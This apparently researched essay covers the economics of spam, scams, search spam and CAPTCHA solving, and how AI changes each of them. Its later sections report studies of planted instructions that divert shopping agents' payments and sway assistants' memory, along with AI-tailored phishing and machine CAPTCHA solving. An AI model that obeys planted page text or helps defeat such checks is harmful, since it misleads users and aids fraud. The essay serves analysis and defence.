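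The counterfeit software trade collapsed after one large software company complained about every programme that sold its products, and then about each new account they opened, until even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to take them. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," someone wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later the same person reported that all the programmes had closed, though two had only stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their accounts. The complaints were not the only cause of the collapse, because a Latvian bank that handled some of the trade also failed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons.

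Pharmacies withstood complaints better. McCoy and colleagues checked whether they could still buy from a pharmacy after one of its accounts had gone out of use. No further purchase succeeded after 4 of the 32 accounts that had drawn a complaint, compared with 26 of the 141 that had not, a slightly higher share. In these data, complaints did not drive pharmacies out of business more often than ordinary banking trouble did. They did force pharmacies to change banks. Only 3 of the 32 accounts were followed by an order through the same bank, compared with 49 of the 141.

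The pharmacies' countermeasures were also expensive. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a copy of their photo ID to screen out investigators. An advertiser for one programme complained that only about a tenth of orders now went through. Other pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, which many customers would not have recognised. Some disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics, risking large fines. In March 2012, another advertiser wrote, "Visa is burning us with napalm."

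Putting pressure on payments has also worked outside spam, against services that flood a chosen website with traffic for a fee. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that action against these services' payment accounts limited what they could do and made it riskier for them to accept payments.

### McColo and the CAN-SPAM Act

The best-known shutdown of a spam host had a much bigger immediate effect. McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers included the operators of several of the largest botnets. Brian Krebs of the *Washington Post* presented evidence of this to the companies that connected McColo to the internet, and on 11 November 2008 they cut it off. The infected computers lost contact with their controllers, and worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight. By late March 2009,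 Google's mail-filtering service was again receiving as much spam as before the shutdown.

McColo was as concentrated a target as the three banks. But its customers needed only servers and a connection, which thousands of other companies sold, and many of the infected computers were still waiting for commands. The shutdown gave users around four months of relief, which was worth having, but it left the spam business intact.

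The US CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, relied on the threat of punishment. It allowed unsolicited commercial e-mail but required senders to use honest headers and subject lines, give a postal address and let recipients opt out. It also overrode most of the stricter state laws. A company with a known address and something to lose had good reason to comply, but Storm's owners were already breaking into computers, so a further offence added little to their risk. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers were sending more than 120 billion messages a day four years after the act took effect. The total might have been higher without the law, but the law plainly did not make spam unprofitable. It worked better where prosecutors could reach the people in charge, and Levchenko and colleagues note that law enforcement closed some sales programmes.

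### Why scam letters were so crude

Pill sellers wanted every customer they could get, but a swindler who has to talk each victim into paying loses time on people who never pay. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) uses this difference to explain why the famous letters promising a share of a West African fortune were so absurd. As StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains the argument, most of the scammer's effort goes into dealing with the people who answer. The scammer's false positives are people who answer, take up hours of correspondence and then see through the story. A ridiculous letter puts them off at the start and leaves mostly the gullible.

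The reasoning applies the profit condition to conversations. If a fraction q of the people who reply eventually pay an amount G, and each conversation costs w, then replies are worth answering only when q × G > w. Here are two letters, with invented numbers, sent to the same list of addresses, where each victim loses $500:

| Letter | Replies | Victims | Takings | Profit at $10 a conversation | Profit at 10 cents |
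|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | $5,000 | –$5,000 | $4,900 |
| Absurd | 100 | 8 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,990 |

The plausible letter finds two more victims but loses money, because a person has to deal with 990 people who will never pay. When an AI model can hold each conversation for ten cents, the plausible letter makes more profit than the other one. In this example, that becomes true once a conversation costs less than about $1.11.

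Cheap conversation should therefore make scam messages more believable and smaller thefts worthwhile. If 1 per cent of those who reply will pay, a scammer who spends $10 on each conversation must take more than $1,000 from each victim to make a profit, while one who spends ten cents must take more than $10. Cheap conversation should also make it worthwhile to target groups in which victims are rare. Herley calculated that when the density of victims falls tenfold, the number an attacker finds can fall a thousandfold, because the attacker must be much choosier about whom to pursue. An attacker who loses almost nothing by pursuing someone who won't pay can be less choosy.

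Herley's theoretical argument shows that an absurd letter can be the profitable choice, but not whether scammers wrote absurd letters for that reason or because they were copying one another.

### Evidence on AI-assisted scams

Experiments support the first prediction, at least on whether AI can write a convincing message cheaply. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested different kinds of phishing e-mail, which tries to trick people into following a harmful link, on 101 volunteers. Generic messages got 12 per cent of recipients to click, while messages that an AI system had tailored to each person got 54 per cent, the same as messages by human experts. In a 2025 Reuters test, about 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in messages written by chatbots. The two results don't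 conflict, because the volunteers and messages differed, but they show that it would be unwise to treat 54 per cent as a general success rate. People who click also don't necessarily lose anything.

Herley's model describes the conversation after the first reply, which *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly. The paper studies romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending someone online before proposing a fake investment. From interviews with 145 insiders, the researchers concluded that 87 per cent of the labour is routine conversation that a language model could take over, and that many operations already use such models. They then had volunteers chat for a week with human operators and an AI agent, without telling them which was which. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, compared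 with 18 per cent for the human operators. The trial was small and the request harmless, but if a similar gap holds in real scams, AI raises q while it lowers w.

Evidence on profits is weaker. The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis reported in 2026 that cryptocurrency scams with traceable payments to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Some of that difference probably arises because large, well-funded operations are more likely to buy such tools. None of these studies tested whether scammers have moved on to smaller thefts, the prediction that would affect the most people. AI makes it less expensive to talk to victims, but scammers still have to collect the money and get it out of reach before the victim complains.

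### What an abusive agent operator would still need

An operator who uses AI agents for fraud or bulk advertising would need a model, computers to run it on, and a way to get paid. For each of these, we can ask, as Levchenko and colleagues did for spam, how many suppliers there are and what it costs to replace one.

Payments remain the strongest chokepoint for anyone selling goods to the public. A fake shop needs a merchant account whether a botnet or an agent brings in the customers, and a test purchase can still identify the bank that handles its payments. Payments look like a weaker chokepoint for scams that take cryptocurrency. In 2012 the counterfeit software sellers tried Bitcoin and failed, according to McCoy and colleagues, but today's romance scammers have weeks to teach a victim how to buy it. For these scams, the nearest equivalent of the 13 banks is the places where people exchange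 cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

Closing an abuser's account with an AI company does the abuser little harm if they can open another in minutes, or switch to a model that anyone may download and nobody can withdraw. A few companies run the best models, but that doesn't by itself make access a chokepoint, just as it didn't when one registrar had 40 per cent of the domain names. A scam conversation needs fluency and patience, which don't require the strongest model. The threat of closure would be a stronger deterrent if AI companies treated heavy users as banks treat risky merchants, by checking who they are and requiring a deposit they could lose.

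Computing power is harder for an agent operator to get than it was for Storm's owners. Almost any infected home computer could send e-mail, but few can run a large model at a useful speed, so an operator using a downloaded model must usually rent specialised hardware. Many companies rent it out, and McColo's customers found new hosts within months, so cutting off one supplier would probably bring only temporary relief. The rent is harder to avoid, and it keeps c above zero, a problem Storm's owners never had. The obvious way around it is to make somebody else pay, as Carmack and Storm's owners did. For an agent operator, that would mean hijacking the accounts of an AI company's legitimate customers.

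## Filters and rankings: machines that judge content

Spam could lead to a payment only if somebody read it, and by the late 1990s a program often screened it first. The earliest filters looked for telltale words. MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) notes that words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" also occur in legitimate mail, and that spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra". The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. His *A Plan for Spam* (2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of his other mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives.

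### How a Bayesian filter works

A Bayesian filter learns from sorted mail how strongly each word points to spam, then combines the evidence from the words in a new message. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, started from Bayes' theorem:

P(junk | message) = P(message | junk) × P(junk) / P(message)

The left side is the probability that a message is junk, given its contents. Few messages are exactly alike, so nobody can measure P(message | junk) directly. The filter instead treats each word as independent evidence and multiplies the words' separate probabilities. That assumption is false ("credit" often appears beside "card"), and it tends to make the filter overconfident. Sahami and colleagues classed a message as junk only if this probability was above 99.9 per cent, because losing a legitimate message is much worse than seeing an advertisement.

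The filter was trained on 2,593 messages that one person had received over a year, then tested on the next week's mail. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly caught 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories about "hype" in the search-engine industry, and the third was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with a comment. In an earlier test on saved mail, the filter had caught 98 per cent of the junk with no false positives, but people save only some of the legitimate mail they read, and the rest can look more like junk.

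Graham's simpler version made the method popular. For each word, let s be its number of occurrences per spam message and g its number per legitimate message. The word's spam probability is

p = s / (s + 2g)

Graham doubled g to protect legitimate mail, and kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99. A word that occurs 400 times in 4,000 spams and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate messages has s = 0.1 and g = 0.0025, so p is about 0.95. The filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

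P = p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

In Graham's mail, "promotion" had a spam probability of 0.99 and "investment" 0.857. A message with no other evidence would score 0.848 / (0.848 + 0.0014), or 99.8 per cent, well above the 90 per cent at which Graham treated mail as spam. If the message also contained "describe", which had never occurred in his 4,000 spams and so had a probability of 0.01, that word would exactly cancel "promotion". The score would fall to 85.7 per cent, and the filter would deliver the message.

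Most spam contained so many suspicious words that one innocent word could not get it past the filter. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. The mailbox was easy to filter, though, because it belonged to a programmer whose friends wrote about Lisp, a programming language that spammers never mentioned.

### Disguises, padding and pictures

Disguised spellings backfired against the new filters. Honest people do not write "V1agra", so a filter that had seen it a few times treated it as stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Spammers then padded their messages with innocent words, as in the example above. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that the filter was still catching over 99.7 per cent of spam a year later. A spammer could guess that "meeting" was an innocent word for most people, but was unlikely to know that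 "Lisp" was one for Graham.

Other filters compared whole messages. *Analysis of Bulk Email Campaigns using a Challenge-Response Anti-Spam System* (Isacenkova, 2013) recounts that by 1999 people had noticed that most spams were near-copies of one another, so users could share a "fingerprint" of each one. This worked until about 2002, when new mailing tools began to vary the text of every copy. Around 2006 many spammers moved the sales pitch into a picture, which left word filters with no useful text to analyze. Filters began extracting text from pictures, and spammers speckled and tilted the letters to prevent this, much as CAPTCHAs do.

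Graham wanted each user to train a separate filter, partly so that spammers could not tune one message to get past them all. The large mail services mostly pooled their users' reports instead. If one recipient in a hundred reports a message, and the service blocks it after 200 reports, then about 20,000 copies of a million-message campaign get through and the service blocks the other 98 per cent. A large service can also see how many strangers received the same link, and what else the sender has done.

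Isacenkova puts spam at 9 per cent of e-mail in 2002, 72 per cent in 2004 and 89 per cent at its peak in 2010, and cites a 2013 report by the security company Symantec that put it at 66 per cent. The security company Kaspersky measured 48.6 per cent in 2022 and 47.3 per cent in 2024. Like the counts of bots, these figures come mainly from companies that sell protection.

The share that reaches inboxes has probably fallen further. According to Isacenkova, spam made up 19 per cent of messages in corporate inboxes in 2011 and 15 per cent in 2012. If two-thirds of all mail was spam in 2012, and filters lost no legitimate mail, they were stopping about 91 per cent of the spam. Google now says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. If spam is 47 per cent of mail, that would leave less than one spam message per thousand in the inbox. Nobody outside Google can check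 this, and people disagree about what spam is. Isacenkova cites findings that filters flagged 16 per cent of marketing e-mail as spam in 2012, although about two-thirds of users were happy to get unsolicited offers from senders they already knew.

### What fluent text changes

Bayesian filters rely on spam having a distinctive vocabulary, which an AI model can avoid when it rewrites a sales pitch. SpamAssassin, a free filter that combines rules with a Bayesian classifier, accepted up to 73.7 per cent of spam messages after a language model reworded them. It accepted at most 0.4 per cent after simple dictionary-based word replacement.

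The rewording cost 0.17 cents per message, or $1,700 per million. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign took in less than $8 per million messages, so the price would have to fall more than two-hundredfold before a pill seller with Storm's response rate could afford a new text for every recipient. Sending each rewording to 10,000 people would reduce the cost to 17 cents per million, but thousands of copies would then match again, and a service that pools reports could block them.

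Spammers have adopted AI all the same. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda studied unsolicited and malicious e-mail from February 2022 to April 2025. The messages had no labels showing whether a person or AI wrote them, so the researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used this older mail to measure how often their detectors mistook human writing for AI (*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, Barracuda, 2025). By April 2025, AI was writing more than 51 per cent of the spam, according to *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025). The estimate was about 14 per cent for messages in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment.

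Barracuda had already detected these messages, so the result shows that spammers use AI but not that AI gets them past filters. The researchers found signs that attackers were using AI to polish their wording and produce several versions of the same message. Kaspersky's figures show no rise in spam's share of e-mail between 2022 and 2024, which makes sense if writing the message was never the expensive part of spamming.

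Tests of the big services' filters disagree about how much rewording helps phishing e-mails get through. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) ran 1,200 e-mails through Gmail's filter. The filter missed 11 of the phishing messages before an AI model reworded them and 117 afterwards, while false positives stayed at 27. Overall accuracy fell from 96.8 to 88.0 per cent. Teesside University reported that when it tested 63 phishing e-mails written by GPT-4, Gmail let through 86 per cent, Outlook 96 per cent and Yahoo 10 per cent. The two Gmail results are too far apart for chance to explain. The researchers may have delivered their messages differently, which would matter because filters also weigh the sender's record.

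Fluency may not help the criminal much once the message arrives, either. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. Messages that a model tailored to each recipient, using facts from web searches, got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The generic messages got about as many clicks whether a person or a model wrote them. Tailored messages are also harder to block using pooled reports because no two are alike, but they still need a link or a reply address. Graham predicted in 2002 that filters would reduce spam to a bland sentence and a web address, and that filtering would then depend on the address.

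### Detecting AI-written text

Yahoo did well in the Teesside test, but it also flagged 58 to 66 per cent of the legitimate messages that AI had written. Graham's formula shows why AI authorship is poor evidence of spam. If we leave out the doubling and treat "written by AI" as a word found in 51 per cent of spam, p is 0.98 when AI writes 1 per cent of legitimate mail. It drops to 0.63 when AI writes 30 per cent, and to 0.5 at 51 per cent, where AI authorship no longer helps to separate spam from legitimate mail. Agents that answer their users' mail increase AI's share of legitimate mail.

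Detectors also make mistakes about who wrote a text. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, and withdrew it within six months. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on English-exam essays by foreign students, and on average the detectors attributed about 61 per cent of the essays to AI. Later detectors do much better on long passages, but that may not help with a three-sentence e-mail.

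### Search spam

An e-mail spammer has to get past a filter and then persuade a person. People who spam search engines write for the ranking program first, because it determines whether anyone will see the page. Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so site owners turned to keyword stuffing, repeating popular search terms hundreds of times, sometimes in white letters on a white background.

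Google's founders reduced its value in 1998 with PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. In its original form the score of page A is

PR(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ PR(T) / C(T)

where the sum runs over every page T that links to A, and C(T) is the number of links on T. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15. Now let a spammer create 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to the same shop. The shop's score becomes 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15, or 127.65, which is 851 times what it would have had alone. Such a network is called a link farm. It is an example of a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by posing as many, and it works because every new page starts with a little influence and costs almost nothing to make.

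Spammers also left links in the comments on other people's blogs. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and MSN agreed to give no ranking credit to links marked "nofollow", and blogging software began to mark links in comments automatically. Marked links lost most of their search value. Comment spam continued anyway, because posting was almost free and some blogs did not use the mark.

Content farms later paid freelancers a few dollars for thin articles matched to popular searches. Google's Panda update of February 2011 lowered the ranking of such sites and noticeably changed the results of 11.8 per cent of American searches. In March 2024 Google banned "scaled content abuse", meaning the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI write them. Google later said that, by its own measure, it had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 per cent. Because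 the rule is based on purpose and scale, Google doesn't have to prove who wrote each page, but purpose isn't easy to prove either.

The supply of AI-written pages is large. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector over 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The share it classed as AI-written reached about half of new articles by late 2024, then levelled off. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, examined 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some AI-written text in 74 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent were entirely AI-written. The results differ partly because Graphite classed each article as either AI-written or human-written, while Ahrefs also counted mixtures.

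Graphite estimated that AI wrote 14 per cent of the articles that rank in Google's results. Its detector had wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT, so the true share may be nearer 10 per cent. The same correction lowers the estimate for new articles only from 50 to 48 per cent. The gap between new and ranked articles suggests that Google's ranking holds back much AI-written material. It doesn't show how much, because search results also include older pages that people wrote before AI writing tools existed.

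### What sways an agent's purchase

An agent that shops for its user also chooses among listings, and sellers have the same reason to study how it chooses as they had to study how Google ranked pages. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to measure how agents choose. Each page showed eight products from real Amazon listings in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one for a typical customer. For each of eight kinds of product, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions, altering prices, ratings and review counts, and adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They made these changes at random so that they could separate the effect of each from the appeal of the product.

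They then fitted a model in which every product has a score U, a weighted sum of its features, and the agent chooses product j with probability

P(j) = e^U(j) / Σ e^U(k)

where the sum covers all eight products. Take a product that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose 10 per cent of the time, so that its weight is 1 and its rivals' combined weight is 9. The "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to U, which multiplies the weight by 2.89. The product's share becomes 2.89 / 11.89, or 24.3 per cent.

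| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models were also more likely to buy products in the top row, but the most favourable column differed between models. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it, and telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, the most favourable row changed from the bottom to the top.

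Allouah and colleagues also had a second AI model help a seller. It saw the page and each product's sales, then rewrote one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of the trials the new description made no significant difference, but one phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share among Gemini shoppers. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the model doing the shopping. This was not fraud or spam, since the product was real and the description was meant to be accurate.

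*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which the sellers had agents too. (Eric Horvitz, one of the team at Microsoft, had co-written the 1998 paper on junk mail.) Agents for up to 100 customers looked for Mexican food or building work, exchanging messages, offers and payments with agents for 300 businesses. In some runs a business cheated by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, frightening customers about its rivals or planting text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent.

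Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, but under the strongest planted instruction the cheating restaurant received an average of 1.6 of 3 possible payments. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating restaurant.

An honest business could also exploit the agents by answering quickly. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor. Customers also did worse when a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3. Their total benefit (the value of what they got minus what they paid) fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Flooding such a market with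 irrelevant listings might therefore harm buyers without deceiving any agent.

All the models in both experiments are more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's agents. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer plain errors, such as overlooking the cheapest of several identical products. But position bias changed from one model to another, and even from one version to the next, so there is little reason to expect every bias to shrink with time.

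### Instructions planted for AI readers

Companies have already tried to influence the assistants that people use. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in e-mail traffic for 60 days and found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies. The links typically sat behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stored this might favour the company months later, in a conversation about something else. All 31 companies were real businesses, including a security firm, and free software had made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft compares the practice to search spam. It did not measure how often the prompts succeeded, and several of the reported cases no longer worked on its own assistant.

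Web pages with instructions planted for AI are still rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions, then removed articles that only discussed the subject. This left 9,676 pages on 285 sites, about 8 pages in a million. The sites' own operators had placed four-fifths of the instructions, and many of these were defensive or silly. The most common instruction was to return random numbers. Others barred the AI from using the text or were meant to make a bot reveal itself. In the whole collection, which included pages from two other sources, about 1,500 of 15,387 instructions were meant to improve somebody's reputation.

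Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised such pages. Compliance peaked at 8 per cent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the models also received the page's structure, presumably because the structure showed that the instruction sat in a comment or another part that visitors never see. Even 0.2 per cent is one success in 500, far above Storm's rate of sales. An odd instruction followed in a summary is worth far less than a sale, but an author can leave a line of hidden text in place for free.

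A search for known phrases misses any wording that nobody has listed, just as the keyword filters of the 1990s did. It also misses descriptions that contain no instructions but use wording that a model tends to favor. The true share of pages written to sway AI readers must therefore be higher than 8 in a million, perhaps much higher.

Google published the results of a similar scan in April 2026. It found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, self-promotion, attempts to keep agents away, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many pages that was. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that people are sharing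 tools. This fits Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the instructions they found.

### Whether the search outcome will recur

Search engines never got rid of spam, but most users found the results good enough. A few companies kept adjusting their ranking methods without publishing the details, and site owners kept trying to guess them.

Continual adjustment seems very likely with agents too. A successful trick is worth money, new ones are easy to try, and only a few companies make the leading models, so each company can change the behaviour of millions of agents at once. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that planted instructions are not a problem you "solve" and then leave behind. The change in Gemini's row preference also shows that an update can move sales between sellers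 who have changed nothing, as Google's ranking updates have done for years.

Secrecy will probably protect agents less than it protected search rankings. A search spammer had to publish pages and wait to see where they ranked, and Google could watch. Allouah and colleagues tested each rewritten description with 200 simulated purchases before any real customer could have seen it. Sellers can do the same in private with any model they can rent or download. Their results will be an imperfect guide to how a commercial agent behaves, because that agent also has instructions from its maker and information about its user.

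Telling an agent what its customer wants may be the better defence, for the same reason that Graham's own vocabulary was hard to imitate. A seller can tune a description to what a model picks by default, but not to a million customers who want different things. Allouah and colleagues found that telling the agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained.

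Giving models the structure of a page also helps against planted commands, and doesn't depend on secrecy. It helps less against persuasion, because a flattering but accurate description looks much the same whether its author wrote it for people or models. A company that tried to penalise descriptions written for models would also penalise many honest sellers.

Agents also make bad results harder for users to notice. Someone searching for a stapler sees ten links and can skip a poor one, but if an agent does the shopping, they may see only the stapler it bought. The agent's maker may not be neutral. Meta, for example, plans to take a cut of the purchases that Muse makes. Google had a similar conflict of interest with advertising, but it labelled the ads and showed the other results beside them.

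## CAPTCHAs: what it costs to pass as human

A CAPTCHA tests the visitor when they try to open an account, post a comment or buy a ticket, whereas a filter checks a message that has already arrived. Luis von Ahn and colleagues coined the name in 2000. By the usual definition, the test must be easy for people to solve, easy for a computer to set and mark, and not easy for a computer to solve. Warped text met both of the computer requirements for years, because a program can distort a word it has been given much more easily than it can read a distorted word it hasn't.

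### From warped letters to risk scores

As programs got better at reading warped text, designers warped it further, which also made it harder for people to read. In 2013 and 2014 Google moved to having visitors tick a box labelled "I'm not a robot" while a script recorded their behaviour on the page. Only visitors whose behaviour left doubt had to solve a puzzle, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of pictures. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 (2018) and Cloudflare's Turnstile (2022) need no puzzle. *C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, cites a 2023 finding that 88 per cent of CAPTCHAs on leading websites were behavioural tests, with or without a puzzle.

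These tests all work in much the same way. The site adds the CAPTCHA company's script to its page, and the script sends the company signals such as mouse movements, along with the answer to any puzzle. The company returns a token, a string of characters that the visitor's browser passes to the site. The site then checks the token directly with the company, so the visitor can't alter the result. The result is usually pass or fail if there was a puzzle. Otherwise, it may be a score for how likely the visitor is to be a bot, and the site chooses which scores to accept.

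CAPTCHAs were originally meant to set a problem that computers can't solve. The scored tests instead rely on fingerprints and behaviour, the same evidence that companies use to count bots, and they produce the same kinds of error as those counts.

### The trade in answers

A bot's owner can get past a CAPTCHA by paying a person to solve it. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the services that arrange this. As customers, they sent CAPTCHAs from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA to eight services, one every five minutes for up to 133 days. They also joined two of the job sites that supplied the answers, as workers. To avoid solving CAPTCHAs for spammers, they sent each one they received back to the same service as paying customers and let its usual workers answer it.

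Seven of the eight services got 86 to 89 per cent of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The largest service had at least 400 to 500 people available at once. To find out where the workers lived, Motoyama and colleagues submitted pictures containing a request for the current time, written in 14 languages. Most workers retyped the request, but of the 1,583 who gave a recognisable time, 78 per cent were in the time zone that covers China.

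The table shows prices per thousand tests. The figures up to 2010 come from Motoyama and colleagues, those for 2012 from *Virtual Sweatshops Defeat Bot-or-Not Tests* (Krebs on Security, 2012), and the last from Nguyen and colleagues.

| Date | Paid to workers | Charged to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About $10 | – |
| Mid-2008 | $1.50 | – |
| Mid-2009 | $1 | – |
| 2010 | $0.50–1 | $1–20, commonly $2 |
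| January 2012 | $0.35–1 | $0.70–1 (one service) |
| About 2023 | – | $1–4 |

Pay fell by about 90% in four years as employers stopped recruiting in Eastern Europe and turned to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. One job site published the earnings of its top 100 workers, which averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 after the site cut its bonuses. Krebs on Security calculated that a worker solving six tests a minute for eight hours would earn about $1 to $2.88 a day. Customers still pay about the same as in 2010, although the tests are almost completely different.

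Nguyen and colleagues investigated what the customers wanted. In 2023 they ran four worker accounts at two services, recorded which web page each test came from, and spoiled the request instead of solving it. In 92 days they saw 425,257 requests, aimed at 1,417 sites. About 60 per cent were for Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Other customers wanted Taylor Swift tickets in Brazil, appointments at a Spanish visa site in China, or data from American state governments. Four accounts saw only part of the trade, so these figures are better evidence of its variety than of its size.

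### Why software lost at first

Spammers tried software before they hired people to solve CAPTCHAs. In 2008, Xrumer, a $540 program for spamming forums, could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several popular forum packages. The packages' developers changed the CAPTCHAs, and in August 2009 Xrumer's author added a connection to services that used people to solve them.

Motoyama and colleagues explained this by comparing CAPTCHAs with spam filters. A spammer can keep writing new messages, and the filter has the harder job of recognising them. With CAPTCHAs the roles are reversed, because the site can switch to a new test cheaply while the attacker has to build software that recognises it. Their example was a solver that costs $10,000 to build and answers 30 per cent of tests correctly. If human answers cost $0.50 per thousand, the number of successes needed to recover the cost is

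N = $10,000 / $0.0005 = 20,000,000

At 30 per cent accuracy, that takes about 67 million attempts. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole industry could solve around a million tests a day, so the solver would have to match 20 days of the industry's output on a single type of test. It was unlikely to keep working long enough to do that. News of a program that could read reCAPTCHA's text appeared on 15 December 2009, and by 24 January reCAPTCHA had changed the text. A $10,000 solver would have needed half of the industry's business to pay for itself in those 40 days.

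The solver's low accuracy would also have exposed it. Many forums blocked an address after five to seven failures, and a program with 30 per cent accuracy would solve only two or three CAPTCHAs before reaching that limit. A site could also infer from a drop in its overall pass rate that someone was using software. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that he had tried automation and found it "a big waste of time".

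They concluded that careful defenders had largely beaten software, though not hired workers, and that a technological breakthrough could give software the advantage.

### What general models change

An attacker using a general AI model that can look at a page and follow its instructions doesn't have to spend the $10,000. AI companies have already paid to develop the model for other purposes, and nobody has to build a separate solver when a site changes its test. The attacker only has to compare the cost of each success with the price of a human answer. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, software is cheaper when a / p is less than that price.

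Specialised software had already regained some of its ability to solve CAPTCHAs. The solver in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021) passed 83 per cent of Google's picture tests. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) tested a commercial solving service whose speed and prices suggested that it used no human workers. The service succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on most kinds of CAPTCHA.

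By 2023, people were not reliably better than programs at solving CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) found that people took between 3.6 and 42.7 seconds on average, depending on the test, and got 50 to 85 per cent right. The bots in earlier research were more accurate and, in nearly every case, faster. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) described software that solved all of Google's picture tests and did not need significantly more challenges than people did to get through.

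*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) then tested seven general models from 2025 on 18 types of visual test. Given only the instructions a person would see, the models passed an average of 42 per cent at the first attempt. Tests that mainly involved recognising something, such as an animal, were easy, and GPT-5 solved them for less than 10 cents per success. The models averaged below 20 per cent on six other types, where each success cost 10 to 100 times as much. These included adding up dice, clicking icons in order and placing a dot at the end of a path.

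A low pass rate protects a site only if the site also limits attempts. If a model passes each independent attempt with probability p, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Over three attempts, that chance is 49 per cent for a model that passes 20 per cent of the time and 78 per cent for one that passes 40 per cent of the time.

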